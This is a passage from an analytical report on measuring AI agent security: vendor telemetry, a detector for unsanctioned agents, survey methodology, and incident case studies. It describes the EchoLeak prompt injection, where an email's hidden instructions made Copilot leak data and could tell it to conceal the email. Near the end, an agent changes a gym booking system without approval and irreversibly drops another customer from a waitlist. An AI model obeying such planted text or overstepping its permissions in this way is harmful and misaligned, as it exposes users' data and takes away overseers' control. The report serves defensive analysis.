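Only 2.3 per cent of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate carried a verified signature under Web Bot Auth, a standard that lets a website confirm which product sent a request. ChatGPT's agent signed 78.4 per cent of its sessions and was the only one to sign at scale. If that rate also holds for its legitimate sessions, it produced at most about 3 per cent of all legitimate agent sessions (2.3 divided by 0.784). The overall figure is therefore low mostly because other products hardly sign at all. A signature shows which company operates the agent, but it doesn't identify the user or prove that the user approved the action.

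Arkose recognises unsigned agents from the browser they drive and from pauses while the model works out its next step. Akamai, which has tried a similar method, found that agents tend to move the mouse directly to a target and click, often with gaps of two to three seconds between movements. Akamai's model wrongly flagged some people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Arkose could also miss unsigned agents that behave enough like people, so the true share of signed sessions could be lower than 2.3 per cent.

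Arkose judges whether a session is legitimate by what the agent seems to be trying to do. It classed 77.4 per cent of AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9 per cent of known bot sessions. But it counts only named products as AI agents and treats all other automation, including an attacker's home-made agent, as bots. Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that this definition explains "a meaningful part" of the gap. The other 22.6 per cent of agent sessions came mostly from tools that anyone can run, and amount to about one in 23,000 protected sessions.

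An agent that looks legitimate may still be doing something the account's owner did not agree to. Hinton asked what would reveal that a purchase made through Muse used a stolen card, and Gosschalk answered that there is often no sign at the level of the agent. The shop would have to notice a mismatch in the payment details or an unusual account history. An agent misled by a malicious web page would probably look legitimate too, since it would log in and pay in its usual way.

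An agent's technical disguise is also a poor guide to whether it is malicious. Instinct, a start-up's personal agent, changes its apparent device across home and mobile networks, as attackers do, and Arkose rated 96.8 per cent of its sessions medium or high risk. Meta's Muse appears as an ordinary Chrome browser, and 24.9 per cent of its sessions received those ratings. Arkose linked no session of either product to an attack. This is reassuring about their early use, but the data cover only the first three weeks of Muse, which launched on 8 September, and Meta is an Arkose customer. The launch date also explains how Muse's sessions could grow more than 30-fold within the month.

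Other analysts would classify these products differently. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a study in which a program that collects web pages under a false identity counts as malicious, so an agent like Muse might be classed as malicious too. Arkose's approach suits its business, because it sells a product, advertised in *Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue*, that sorts agents into customers, authorised agents and adversaries.

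*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports, alongside its figures on agents, that 70.5 per cent of registration sessions were attempts to create fake accounts. That number covers all traffic on registration pages, including people and ordinary bots, so it does not measure fraud by agents.

Attackers also pretend to be agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in one October week, the security company Cequence counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace that used the name of a popular consumer agent. All the visits went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because attackers were trying out stolen passwords. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

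At a telecoms company, Cequence saw the reverse. New automated traffic that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser grew to between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. The automated visitors logged in, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. When a new browser version came out, human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but about 98 per cent of the automated traffic switched within 48 hours, evidently because a single operator had updated all its cloud browsers at once.

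In 85 per cent of the 281,627 agent visits in a separate Cequence sample, the agent only read pages or compared products. Arkose's data cover logins, purchases and similar steps, so they leave out most such visits.

### Can other companies expect the same results?

Companies that buy software for finding AI agents probably suspect that they have some. Their employees may use more agents than people elsewhere, which would make Nudge's median too high for companies in general. These companies also care enough about security to pay for it and may already have removed their worst agents, which would make Arrakis's figures too low. Correcting for either effect requires knowing how many customers the vendors have, how large those customers are and what they do. Hinton's article at least names some of Arkose's customers and their industries.

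In a random sample of 2,000 agents, the margin of error for a figure like 76 per cent would be about two percentage points. Arrakis's sample may be larger, but its agents come in groups from particular companies, so one customer with a thousand forgotten test agents could produce much of the result. For the same reason, the 76 per cent figure does not measure the share of agents that are dormant at a typical company. Nudge avoids this problem by counting organisations, but this gives a firm with 50 employees the same weight as a bank.

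Trends are even harder to measure. A vendor's numbers can rise because agents are spreading, because the vendor has gained a different kind of customer, or because its software can now detect another product. Arkose's 65.2 per cent, for example, includes personal agents that the company had only recently begun to detect.

Customer data are much stronger evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. A working webhook that starts an abandoned agent shows that the problem is real, however the customers were sampled. A company that wants to know its own share of such agents will learn more by repeating Arrakis's count on its own platforms than by adopting Arrakis's figure of 76 per cent.

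### Finding unsanctioned agents on employees' computers

An unsanctioned agent runs without the approval or knowledge of the people responsible for security. Managers surveyed about such agents can't report the ones nobody has noticed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how software can find unsanctioned agents on Windows computers. It cites a vendor's finding that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's actual AI use. The vendor studied customers of its own discovery product, so its total for AI use can include only what that product found.

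Canale and Soulis think the problem could grow quickly because agents create scripts, automations and other software that nobody has approved, and some of this software can create more. They describe the number of unapproved items *X* from one month to the next as

*X*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ + σφ) *X*(*t*) + ρ*A*(*t*).

Here δ is the share of items that the company removes or employees abandon each month, φ is the share that are agentic, and σ is the number of new items each agentic item creates per month. The last term is the number of items that employees' agents add, with *A* users creating ρ items each. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of items grows exponentially. For example, if a tenth of the items are agentic and each creates one new item a month, at least 10 per cent of all items would have to be removed or abandoned every month to prevent exponential growth. Canale and Soulis know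 of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any company has reached the threshold, so the model shows why removal matters but doesn't predict growth.

A company has to find these items before it can remove them, and agents are hard to tell from other software. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many programs that developers use all day. Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a program into its behaviour, such as the processes it starts, and its identity, such as its name and the service it contacts. They call two programs behavioural twins if their behaviour is the same but their identities differ. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both twins, so if only one is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm about the other.

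A script can ask a language model what to do and pass the answer to the command line. If it contacts a software directory instead of the model, it is ordinary automation, but it behaves identically. Canale and Soulis accept that richer behavioural data, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives, might separate real agents from real automation, but they tested only simpler rules.

Their own program, Agent Detector, detects agents by both identity and behaviour. It has a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model service addresses. Once an hour it looks for processes that connect to one of these services and also run commands. It also checks installed software, traces of past use and the files where agents list their MCP servers, so it can find some agents that aren't running. It doesn't read prompts or documents.

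The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 agents they had written for this purpose, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless workload that behaved like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of those workloads and found each of the 12 agents in most runs. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, short enough to repeat every hour on a laptop.

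The misses depended largely on timing. Many model services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from the computer's record of recently looked-up names, which lasts only one to five minutes. When an agent ran intermittently, a single scan found it about a third of the time. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding it at least once (1 − (2/3)⁸). Scans that always run on the hour could still miss an agent that always starts at ten past.

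Agent Detector also misses agents that run very briefly, reach their model through an unlisted intermediary, or run inside WSL 2, which runs Linux programs on Windows. Its main rule misses agents whose tools never open a command line, though other traces may reveal them. The study did not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud, like many of those Nudge counted. Canale and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors. They also wrote both the detector and the test agents, so the detector could perform considerably worse on a large company's laptops.

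Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether an agent is unsanctioned, because that depends on the company's list of approved tools. When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's policy and records the user's acknowledgement, but it doesn't block the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents without being able to see them would only push employees towards less visible ones. They designed the program for employees who want to get their work done and have no reason to hide, and they concede that someone with administrator rights can evade it.

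## What surveys of companies report, and how far to trust them

Telemetry can show that an agent holds a credential, but researchers have to ask people whether the agent's mistakes have cost the company money and whether managers think they have the agent under control. Surveys can also reach companies that never bought a product for finding agents. Surveys put the share of companies that have had some kind of agent incident at anywhere from about one in five to 98 per cent. Most of that range comes from differences in what the surveys counted and whom they asked.

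### The main surveys

Three of the surveys come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on cloud security, and a different security company paid for each. Token Security paid for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), Zenity for the survey announced in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and Strata for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

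Other sellers published surveys under their own names. Gravitee (2026) makes software for managing agents and the interfaces they call. Akeyless' *2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security* (2026) comes from a company that manages credentials, and NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) comes from a company that sells protection for agents. Cequence hired the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for its survey. Lagonsin's *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (2026) attributes a widely reported October survey of 1,100 decision-makers to Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* is the exception because it comes from a news outlet that sells no agent security.

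| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What they were asked or reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
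| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | Published February 2026 | Number not in the summary | "Highly confident" that identity systems can manage agents | 18% |
| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives in the US and UK | "Experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Akeyless | Published 2026 | 400 security and IT leaders | Agents have already accessed data they shouldn't | 45% |
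| EMA for Cequence | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more staff | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Illumio | Published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| NeuralTrust | August and September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% |
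| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 people at firms with more than 100 staff | A confirmed incident, or a near miss caught before harm | 18%, plus 36% near misses |

NeuralTrust's row gives the question itself. The other rows follow the published results, whose wording may differ from the questionnaire.

Gravitee's 88 per cent is often cited with a sample of 919, but Gravitee's own announcement attributes it to research on 750 executives. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved AI, the 919 were participants in leadership and technical roles, and the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed the 750 executives separately. The executives worked at firms with at least 250 employees, and 500 of them were in the US, according to the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026).

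### Why incident rates run from 20 to 98 per cent

Near misses account for much of the headline figures. VentureBeat's is 54 per cent, but only 18 per cent of its respondents had a confirmed incident. EMA's 65 per cent consists of 29 per cent that reported measurable impact and 36 per cent that reported a near miss. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes the 29 per cent as a share of the companies whose agents overstepped, which would be only 19 per cent of all companies. But 29 and 36 per cent add up to 65 only if both are shares of the whole sample.

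Gravitee counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, so a company that investigated a strange log entry and found nothing wrong could truthfully say that it had "suspected" an incident. The question also covered data privacy, and Gravitee's announcement gives no separate figure for confirmed cases. By March, Gravitee was writing that more than 80 per cent of firms in all major industries reported "security breaches and data leaks", without the word "suspected". NeuralTrust made a similar change in describing its much lower figure. It asked about a "security incident" but announced that one in five organisations had suffered a "breach", which most readers would take to mean that someone gained access or data leaked.

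NeuralTrust's figure is low partly because many of its respondents had no agents. Forty-six per cent had not started using them, 40 per cent were running pilots, and only 14 per cent had gone further. Thirty-two organisations (19.5 per cent) reported an incident. If all of these were among the about 89 that had at least a pilot, the rate among organisations with agents was about 36 per cent. Some of the incidents must have happened before full deployment, since only about 23 organisations had got that far.

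Gravitee's sample probably included fewer companies without agents, but it seems to have included some. Shadow AI Watch reports that 80.9 per cent of the technical teams were testing agents or running them in production. If the same was true of the executives' companies, at least 7 per cent of those companies reported a confirmed or suspected incident without testing or running agents. An unapproved agent or a supplier's agent could explain a few of these cases. In others, respondents may have defined "agent" loosely.

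The highest figure comes from an Economist Enterprise survey, supported by the data security company Rubrik, of more than 800 business decision-makers who all had agents in live operation. According to the announcement carried by the news agency AAP, 98 per cent had experienced a "disruptive" incident related to an agent. Such an incident need not involve security, since an agent that stops working is also disruptive. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another high figure, 95 per cent, from a survey of 600 heads of security by the security company Trellix. That figure refers to "insider risk" from agents, which a company can report before anything has gone wrong.

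Illumio's 76 per cent covers several kinds of event. The most common, at 35 per cent, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, which an ordinary chatbot can also produce. Three other items are closer to what people mean by an agent incident: an agent or tool connecting to systems without security approval (26 per cent of organisations), AI accessing data it should not have reached (24 per cent), and AI producing or triggering an unauthorised action (24 per cent). Some companies may have reported more than one of these, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 26 to 74 per cent.

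Identical survey results can describe different things. The surveys for Token Security and Cequence both produced a figure of 65 per cent. More than half of Cequence's cases were near misses, while none of Token Security's respondents said that their incidents had no material effect on the business, according to The Paypers, a news site about payments. Among organisations with incidents, 61 per cent reported data exposure, 43 per cent operational disruption and 35 per cent financial losses. It would be surprising if every agent incident at more than 250 organisations had done material harm. Respondents may have counted only incidents that did, or the answer options may have made it awkward to report an incident with little effect.

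The answer format also affects what surveys report about scope violations. In the survey for Zenity, only 8 per cent said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. In EMA's, just over a third knew of no action outside an agent's scope, according to the news site TechInformed. Zenity's respondents seem to have chosen from a scale of frequencies, since the Cloud Security Alliance explains that its headline figure of 53 per cent means agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". On such a scale, a careful person avoids a claim as strong as "never" even without a particular case in mind, whereas someone asked whether a violation has happened will probably think of actual events.

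### Conflicting figures for Akeyless

Akeyless says on its page that 45 per cent of respondents' agents have already accessed data they shouldn't. The blog post *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* attributes a different finding to the company, that two thirds of enterprises suspect their agents have gone beyond their intended scope.

The two figures are probably compatible. Akeyless also reports that 70 per cent of organisations use agents. If the 45 per cent is a share of all 400 respondents, it represents 180 organisations, or 64 per cent of the 280 with agents, which is close to two thirds. "Suspect" and "have accessed" are still different claims, and a respondent without good logs may only be able to suspect. Until it is clear which respondents the percentage is based on, Akeyless's own 45 per cent is the safer figure to cite.

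The same post also credits Akeyless with Gravitee's findings that 88 per cent had confirmed or suspected incidents and that only 14.4 per cent send agents into production with full approval. Someone who saw these numbers in both the post and Gravitee's report might think that two surveys had produced the same result. Readers could also confuse Gravitee's report with NeuralTrust's, because both are called *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, though one has the highest incident rate in the table and the other has nearly the lowest.

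### Confidence compared with checking

In EMA's survey for Cequence, 94 per cent of respondents were confident that their agents have no more access than they need, but only 33 per cent give agents least-privilege access. At least 61 per cent are therefore confident without restricting access in this way. Another 38 per cent of respondents grant broad standing access and review it periodically, about 8 per cent grant it and rarely or never review it, nearly 11 per cent give the agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9 per cent have no consistent process.

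Cequence's headline exaggerates the contradiction. The 94 per cent combines 48.5 per cent who were "very confident" with 45.5 per cent who were "somewhat confident", and the second group may have had doubts. TechInformed describes the 33 per cent who grant only the access a task requires as answering about new agents, so some respondents may have reduced older agents' access later. A manager who reviewed all permissions last month also has some reason for confidence. But even the "very confident" outnumber those who grant only the access required, and periodic reviews don't stop an agent from misusing its access between them.

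*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Illumio found a similar gap. Eighty-four per cent of respondents claimed visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers can be true, because a company can know that an agent is connected to the customer database without knowing which records it read, which the company would need to know after a theft.

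Survey answers about visibility depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey for Token Security, 68 per cent had high confidence in their visibility. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, described in Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*, only 23 per cent claimed "full visibility" of their agents, and Rubrik thinks even that figure is probably too high. The survey for Strata included a more specific question, whether respondents had a real-time registry of agents, and 21 per cent did.

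In Token Security's survey, 82 per cent of respondents had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. At least half of all respondents must therefore have found an unknown agent and still been highly confident. That confidence may be reasonable, because a company that searches well finds more agents, and one that has found none may not have looked. The respondents didn't say how many agents they were still missing, and could hardly have known.

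People also seem to judge agents in general more harshly than their own. In a survey described by Security Point Break (2026), nearly three quarters said that agents often get more access than they need. That fits well with the 67 per cent in the EMA survey who did not provision their agents with least privilege, though it seems to contradict Cequence's 94 per cent from the same survey. When answers about confidence and practice conflict, those about practice deserve more weight, because a respondent can look up how the company sets permissions, while confidence may rest on having read the policy. Cequence's own head of security, Randolph Barr, told SecureWorld that such confidence usually measures compliance with a process.

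### Sampling error, and the larger errors it leaves out

If a survey draws *n* organisations at random and a share *p* answers yes, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin is largest when *p* is one half, where the formula reduces to 0.98/√*n*. For the surveys here, it gives these margins:

| Respondents | Survey | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | VentureBeat | ±9.5 points |
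| 202 | EMA for Cequence | ±6.9 points |
| 418 | Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | ±4.8 points |
| 1,100 | Illumio | ±3.0 points |

The incident rates differ by more than sampling error can explain. The margin of error is about 6 points for NeuralTrust's 19.5 per cent and 2 points for Gravitee's 88 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance found incidents at 47 per cent of organisations in a survey for Zenity and at 65 per cent in one for Token Security a few months later. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6.5 points between those two surveys, and the actual gap is 18. The number of agents may have grown over the winter, but a different questionnaire or a different mix of respondents is at least as likely to have caused the increase.

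Comparisons between small groups within a survey are less reliable. VentureBeat compared organisations where agents share credentials with organisations where each agent has its own. In the sharing group, 47 of 74 had an incident or near miss (63.5 per cent), against 9 of 22 in the other group (40.9 per cent). VentureBeat warns that the second group is small and that the link doesn't prove a cause, but also writes that the difference of 23 points "suggests significance". The margin of error on that difference is also about 23 points, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the comparison is worth repeating with more companies.

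All these margins assume that every eligible organisation had a known chance of being selected, which is rarely true of business surveys. Polling firms often recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for a small payment, then screen them by job title and employer. VentureBeat says that its sample is self-selected and not a probability sample. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a public questionnaire on SurveyMonkey, is a simple example of self-selection, because anyone who finds the link and cares enough about agent security can fill it in.

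Suppose that 40 per cent of companies have had an incident, and that people at those companies are twice as likely as others to complete a questionnaire about agents. The survey will then report 57 per cent (0.8 divided by 1.4). With 1,100 respondents, the margin of error is about three points, which gives a range of 54 to 60 per cent, far above the true 40. A sample ten times as large would narrow the range but would not correct this bias.

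Paying respondents gives people a reason to claim to be technology chiefs whose companies run agents, and the polling firm can't always check. Careless or invented answers distort small percentages most. In EMA's survey, 3.5 per cent said that they most often first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives that figure as seven organisations, so three people clicking at random could account for nearly half of them.

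Headlines also tend to present percentages of respondents as percentages of companies. If two managers at the same bank take part, their one incident is counted twice. The samples also differ. In EMA's survey, 71 per cent of respondents worked for organisations with headquarters in North America and 49 per cent for firms with 1,000 to 2,499 staff. Two thirds of VentureBeat's respondents worked for firms with at most 1,000. Neither sample provides much evidence about a European hospital group or a bank with 100,000 employees.

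### What sponsorship changes

Most of these sponsors, like the vendors that publish telemetry, gain from alarming results. In its announcement, Gravitee converts the 47 per cent of agents that are not monitored into 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue", then describes its own platform for managing agents. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", although more than half said only "occasionally or sometimes".

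Some of the errors are in the summaries of the survey results. NeuralTrust writes that 72 per cent of organisations have implemented agents or are scaling them, but only 54 per cent of its respondents had at least a pilot. It also predicts that a third of enterprises will run more than 500 agents by 2028, though only 10 per cent of respondents expected to have that many in three years. Cequence reports that 31 per cent of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. But according to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their pilots that did not reach production, so the 31 per cent is a share of respondents, not pilots.

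Sponsorship doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. NeuralTrust sells protection for agents but published one of the lowest incident rates. Illumio sells network segmentation but reported that only 27 per cent of respondents thought advanced AI had made segmentation more important. Zenity paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts processed the answers, according to the announcement. This arrangement gives the sponsor a good deal of influence over the choice of questions but little over the percentages.

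Few organisations without a product to sell ask these questions at all, so discarding every sponsored survey would leave very little. A more useful test is whether a finding recurs when the sponsor, the sample and the wording change. Some do:

- *Incomplete records.* EMA found that 46 per cent could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days. In Illumio's survey, 51 per cent did not say they could fully audit every action. For Strata, 84 per cent doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).
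- *Shared credentials.* VentureBeat found them somewhere among the agents of 69 per cent of organisations. In the survey that Security Point Break describes, 43 per cent relied on shared or generic service accounts. Strata's respondents most often used static API keys, passwords and shared accounts.
- *Agents that nobody retires.* Only 21 per cent of Token Security's respondents had a formal process for it, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they retire agents fully. Arrakis's count of dormant agents with working credentials supports this from a different kind of data.

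EMA's survey may understate how many companies have agents that share credentials. Only 3 per cent said that their agents share or inherit them, which makes the survey look like an exception, but this was one of the possible answers to a question about identity rules. Another 32 per cent said that their company requires separate identities but doesn't consistently enforce the rule, and many of their agents may share credentials too.

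Osterman Research, which studies the security market and runs its own surveys, writes in *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026) that most of the research it reads also shows agents spreading faster than the measures to protect them. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because surveys that share a method share its faults. If people worried about agents are more likely to answer, every survey will over-represent them. VentureBeat's results are valuable because the outlet has no product to promote, although alarming numbers attract readers as well as customers. Its share of near misses, 36 per cent, is the same as EMA's, but with samples this small, some of that agreement is luck.

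The recurring findings are good enough for a security team to act on. A company can test in an afternoon whether it can produce one agent's record for the past month, and it doesn't need to know whether 46 or 51 per cent of other companies would fail. But these surveys can't supply the actual rates that an insurer needs to set a premium, or that a regulator needs to decide whether incidents are common enough to justify a new rule.

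### What a better survey would ask

A reliable survey would start with a definition of AI agents that excludes ordinary scripts. *AI Agent Security & Identity* describes agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which also covers a script that copies files every night. Someone with 200 such scripts and no language model could truthfully report having "more than 100" agents. The answers to a question about how the number of agents has changed range from "stable" to "growing faster than we can track or govern", with no option for a company that has reduced the number. Respondents can answer that they don't know, which every survey on this subject should allow.

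Questions about events and records would replace most of the questions about confidence. For example:

1. How many systems do you run in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools? How many of them can change live data or send messages outside the company?
2. In the past 12 months, how often did one of these systems do something its owner had not intended? How many of these cases have you confirmed?
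3. Take the most recent confirmed case. What did the agent do, was an attacker involved, did data leave the company, what did it cost, and who noticed?
4. Take the agent that ran most recently. Which permissions does it hold, and when did it last use each one?
5. How long did it take you to find the answer to question 4?

Question 2 would separate confirmed incidents from suspicions, and question 3 would separate security incidents from ordinary failures. Researchers could use the number of agents from question 1 to calculate incidents per agent. At present, a bank with 1,000 agents and one incident counts the same as a shop whose only agent fails every week.

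The researchers would also ask more than one person at each company. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) partly does this by surveying separate groups of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers, which lets readers compare what executives believe with what employees say they do. Surveying a head of security and an engineer from the same company would be better, because any disagreement would then be about the same agents. For a subset of companies, someone could compare the answers with the logs.

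Finally, the researchers would draw the sample at random from a register of businesses, including those without agents, and publish the response rate, the full questionnaire and every answer. This is expensive. In the survey for Strata, 40 per cent of organisations had agents in production. At that rate, a survey needs 1,000 completed responses to reach 400 companies with working agents, and more if the share of companies with agents is lower in general than among Strata's respondents. Even then, the margin of error for those 400 would be almost five percentage points.

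## What incidents and disclosed flaws show

Surveys count incidents but rarely describe them. Published cases usually identify the agent, what it could access and what was lost, but nobody selected them to be representative. Newspapers and databases tend to mix three kinds of case. A *flaw* is a weakness that researchers demonstrated, usually after warning the maker privately. An *attack* has a perpetrator and victims. An *accident* is harm that an agent causes without being attacked. A flaw may have exposed thousands of companies without harming any of them, while an attack or accident harmed at least one victim.

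### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victims

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It can read an employee's mail and the files they have permission to open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending the employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

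The email would be about an everyday topic, such as the company's leave policy, and contain instructions for Copilot worded as a request to the human reader. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the employee later asked Copilot about that topic. Copilot found the email and followed the instructions. The data was then sent out in the web address of an image that loaded automatically, much as in the ForcedLeak case. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to use Copilot.

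Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports only that there was no evidence of exploitation. This more cautious wording is better because the email could tell Copilot not to mention the email, and a victim would have noticed at most a broken image. Only Microsoft was well placed to look for any earlier thefts, and about four months passed between the discovery and the fix.

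As far as anyone knows, no customer lost anything to EchoLeak, and the only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration. Reddy and Gujral still call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The product was real and the flaw was severe, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. A severity score measures how much harm an attacker could do, though readers can easily mistake it for a measure of harm done.

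In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) said that other assistants might have the same weakness. Aim Labs sells a guardrail against it, so it had a commercial interest in saying so, but related flaws did keep appearing in Copilot itself. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists one from March 2026 that also let outsiders obtain information, with a severity score of 7.1 and no known exploitation. Microsoft published another in June (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

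### Stolen tokens and a poisoned package

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that let Drift save what it learned to those companies' Salesforce accounts. In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens and spent at least ten days copying contacts and support cases from the accounts. Google's threat intelligence researchers, who published the first detailed account of the theft, found that the attackers then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. The researchers estimated that the theft might affect more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were among those that confirmed losing data.

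The attackers did not have to mislead the chat agent, or even talk to it, because a stolen token works without the agent.

postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, although Postmark had not written it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, notes that its developer published 15 clean releases before adding code to steal email. The security company Koi discovered the theft in September 2025 and traced it to one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an outside address. The package could read anything agents emailed through it, including invoices and password resets.

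Koi estimated that about 300 organisations used the package, assuming that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The number of stolen emails is unknown. A company that checked any of the first 15 versions before installing the package would have found nothing wrong, but if it updated automatically, it would then have received the sixteenth. Such updates can spread quickly. Kodathala cites a report of about 47,000 downloads of tampered versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in the three hours they were available. Automated builds inflate download counts, so the number of victims can't be determined from that figure either.

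### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea rejects this. Binance's own account, published on 3 November, describes four stages.

- *June.* An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, which hold the cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool after clicking on a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
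- *September.* A second engineer interviewed for a job at a company that did not exist and downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software missed.
- *20 October.* From that computer, the hackers used an internal Binance AI tool to help them take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one from June. On that engineer's machine they found a token with permission to deploy software.
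- *29 October.* Working from the other wallet engineer's computer, they used the stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and other currencies followed.

The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance froze about $2.85 billion and says it is repaying its customers.

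This account says little about the AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's summary, which lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques, but also reports that they reached the tool through the second engineer's computer. They may have altered the tool, tricked its model or used it with the engineer's login. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so it probably considers the tool's access part of the problem. There is no public information on what the tool could access or whether it could act by itself, as an agent does.

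People were also quick to blame attackers' use of AI and employees' AI-written code, but the published stages of the theft include neither. The day after the theft, and four days before Binance explained it, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a commentator who took it as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", which may well be true of hacking in general. The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from loose instructions.

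Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a more careful reading in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thinks the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he says "None of it required a model". This fits Binance's account well, though the hackers could have used a model to write the malware or the recruiter's messages without leaving a trace. Older methods would still have been enough, so a company can't attribute the theft to the hackers' technology.

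### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia, trying to book gym classes for its user, changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ABC News reported the case on 10 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre responded with a warning, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The warning relies on the ABC's report and does not mention an investigation by the agency.

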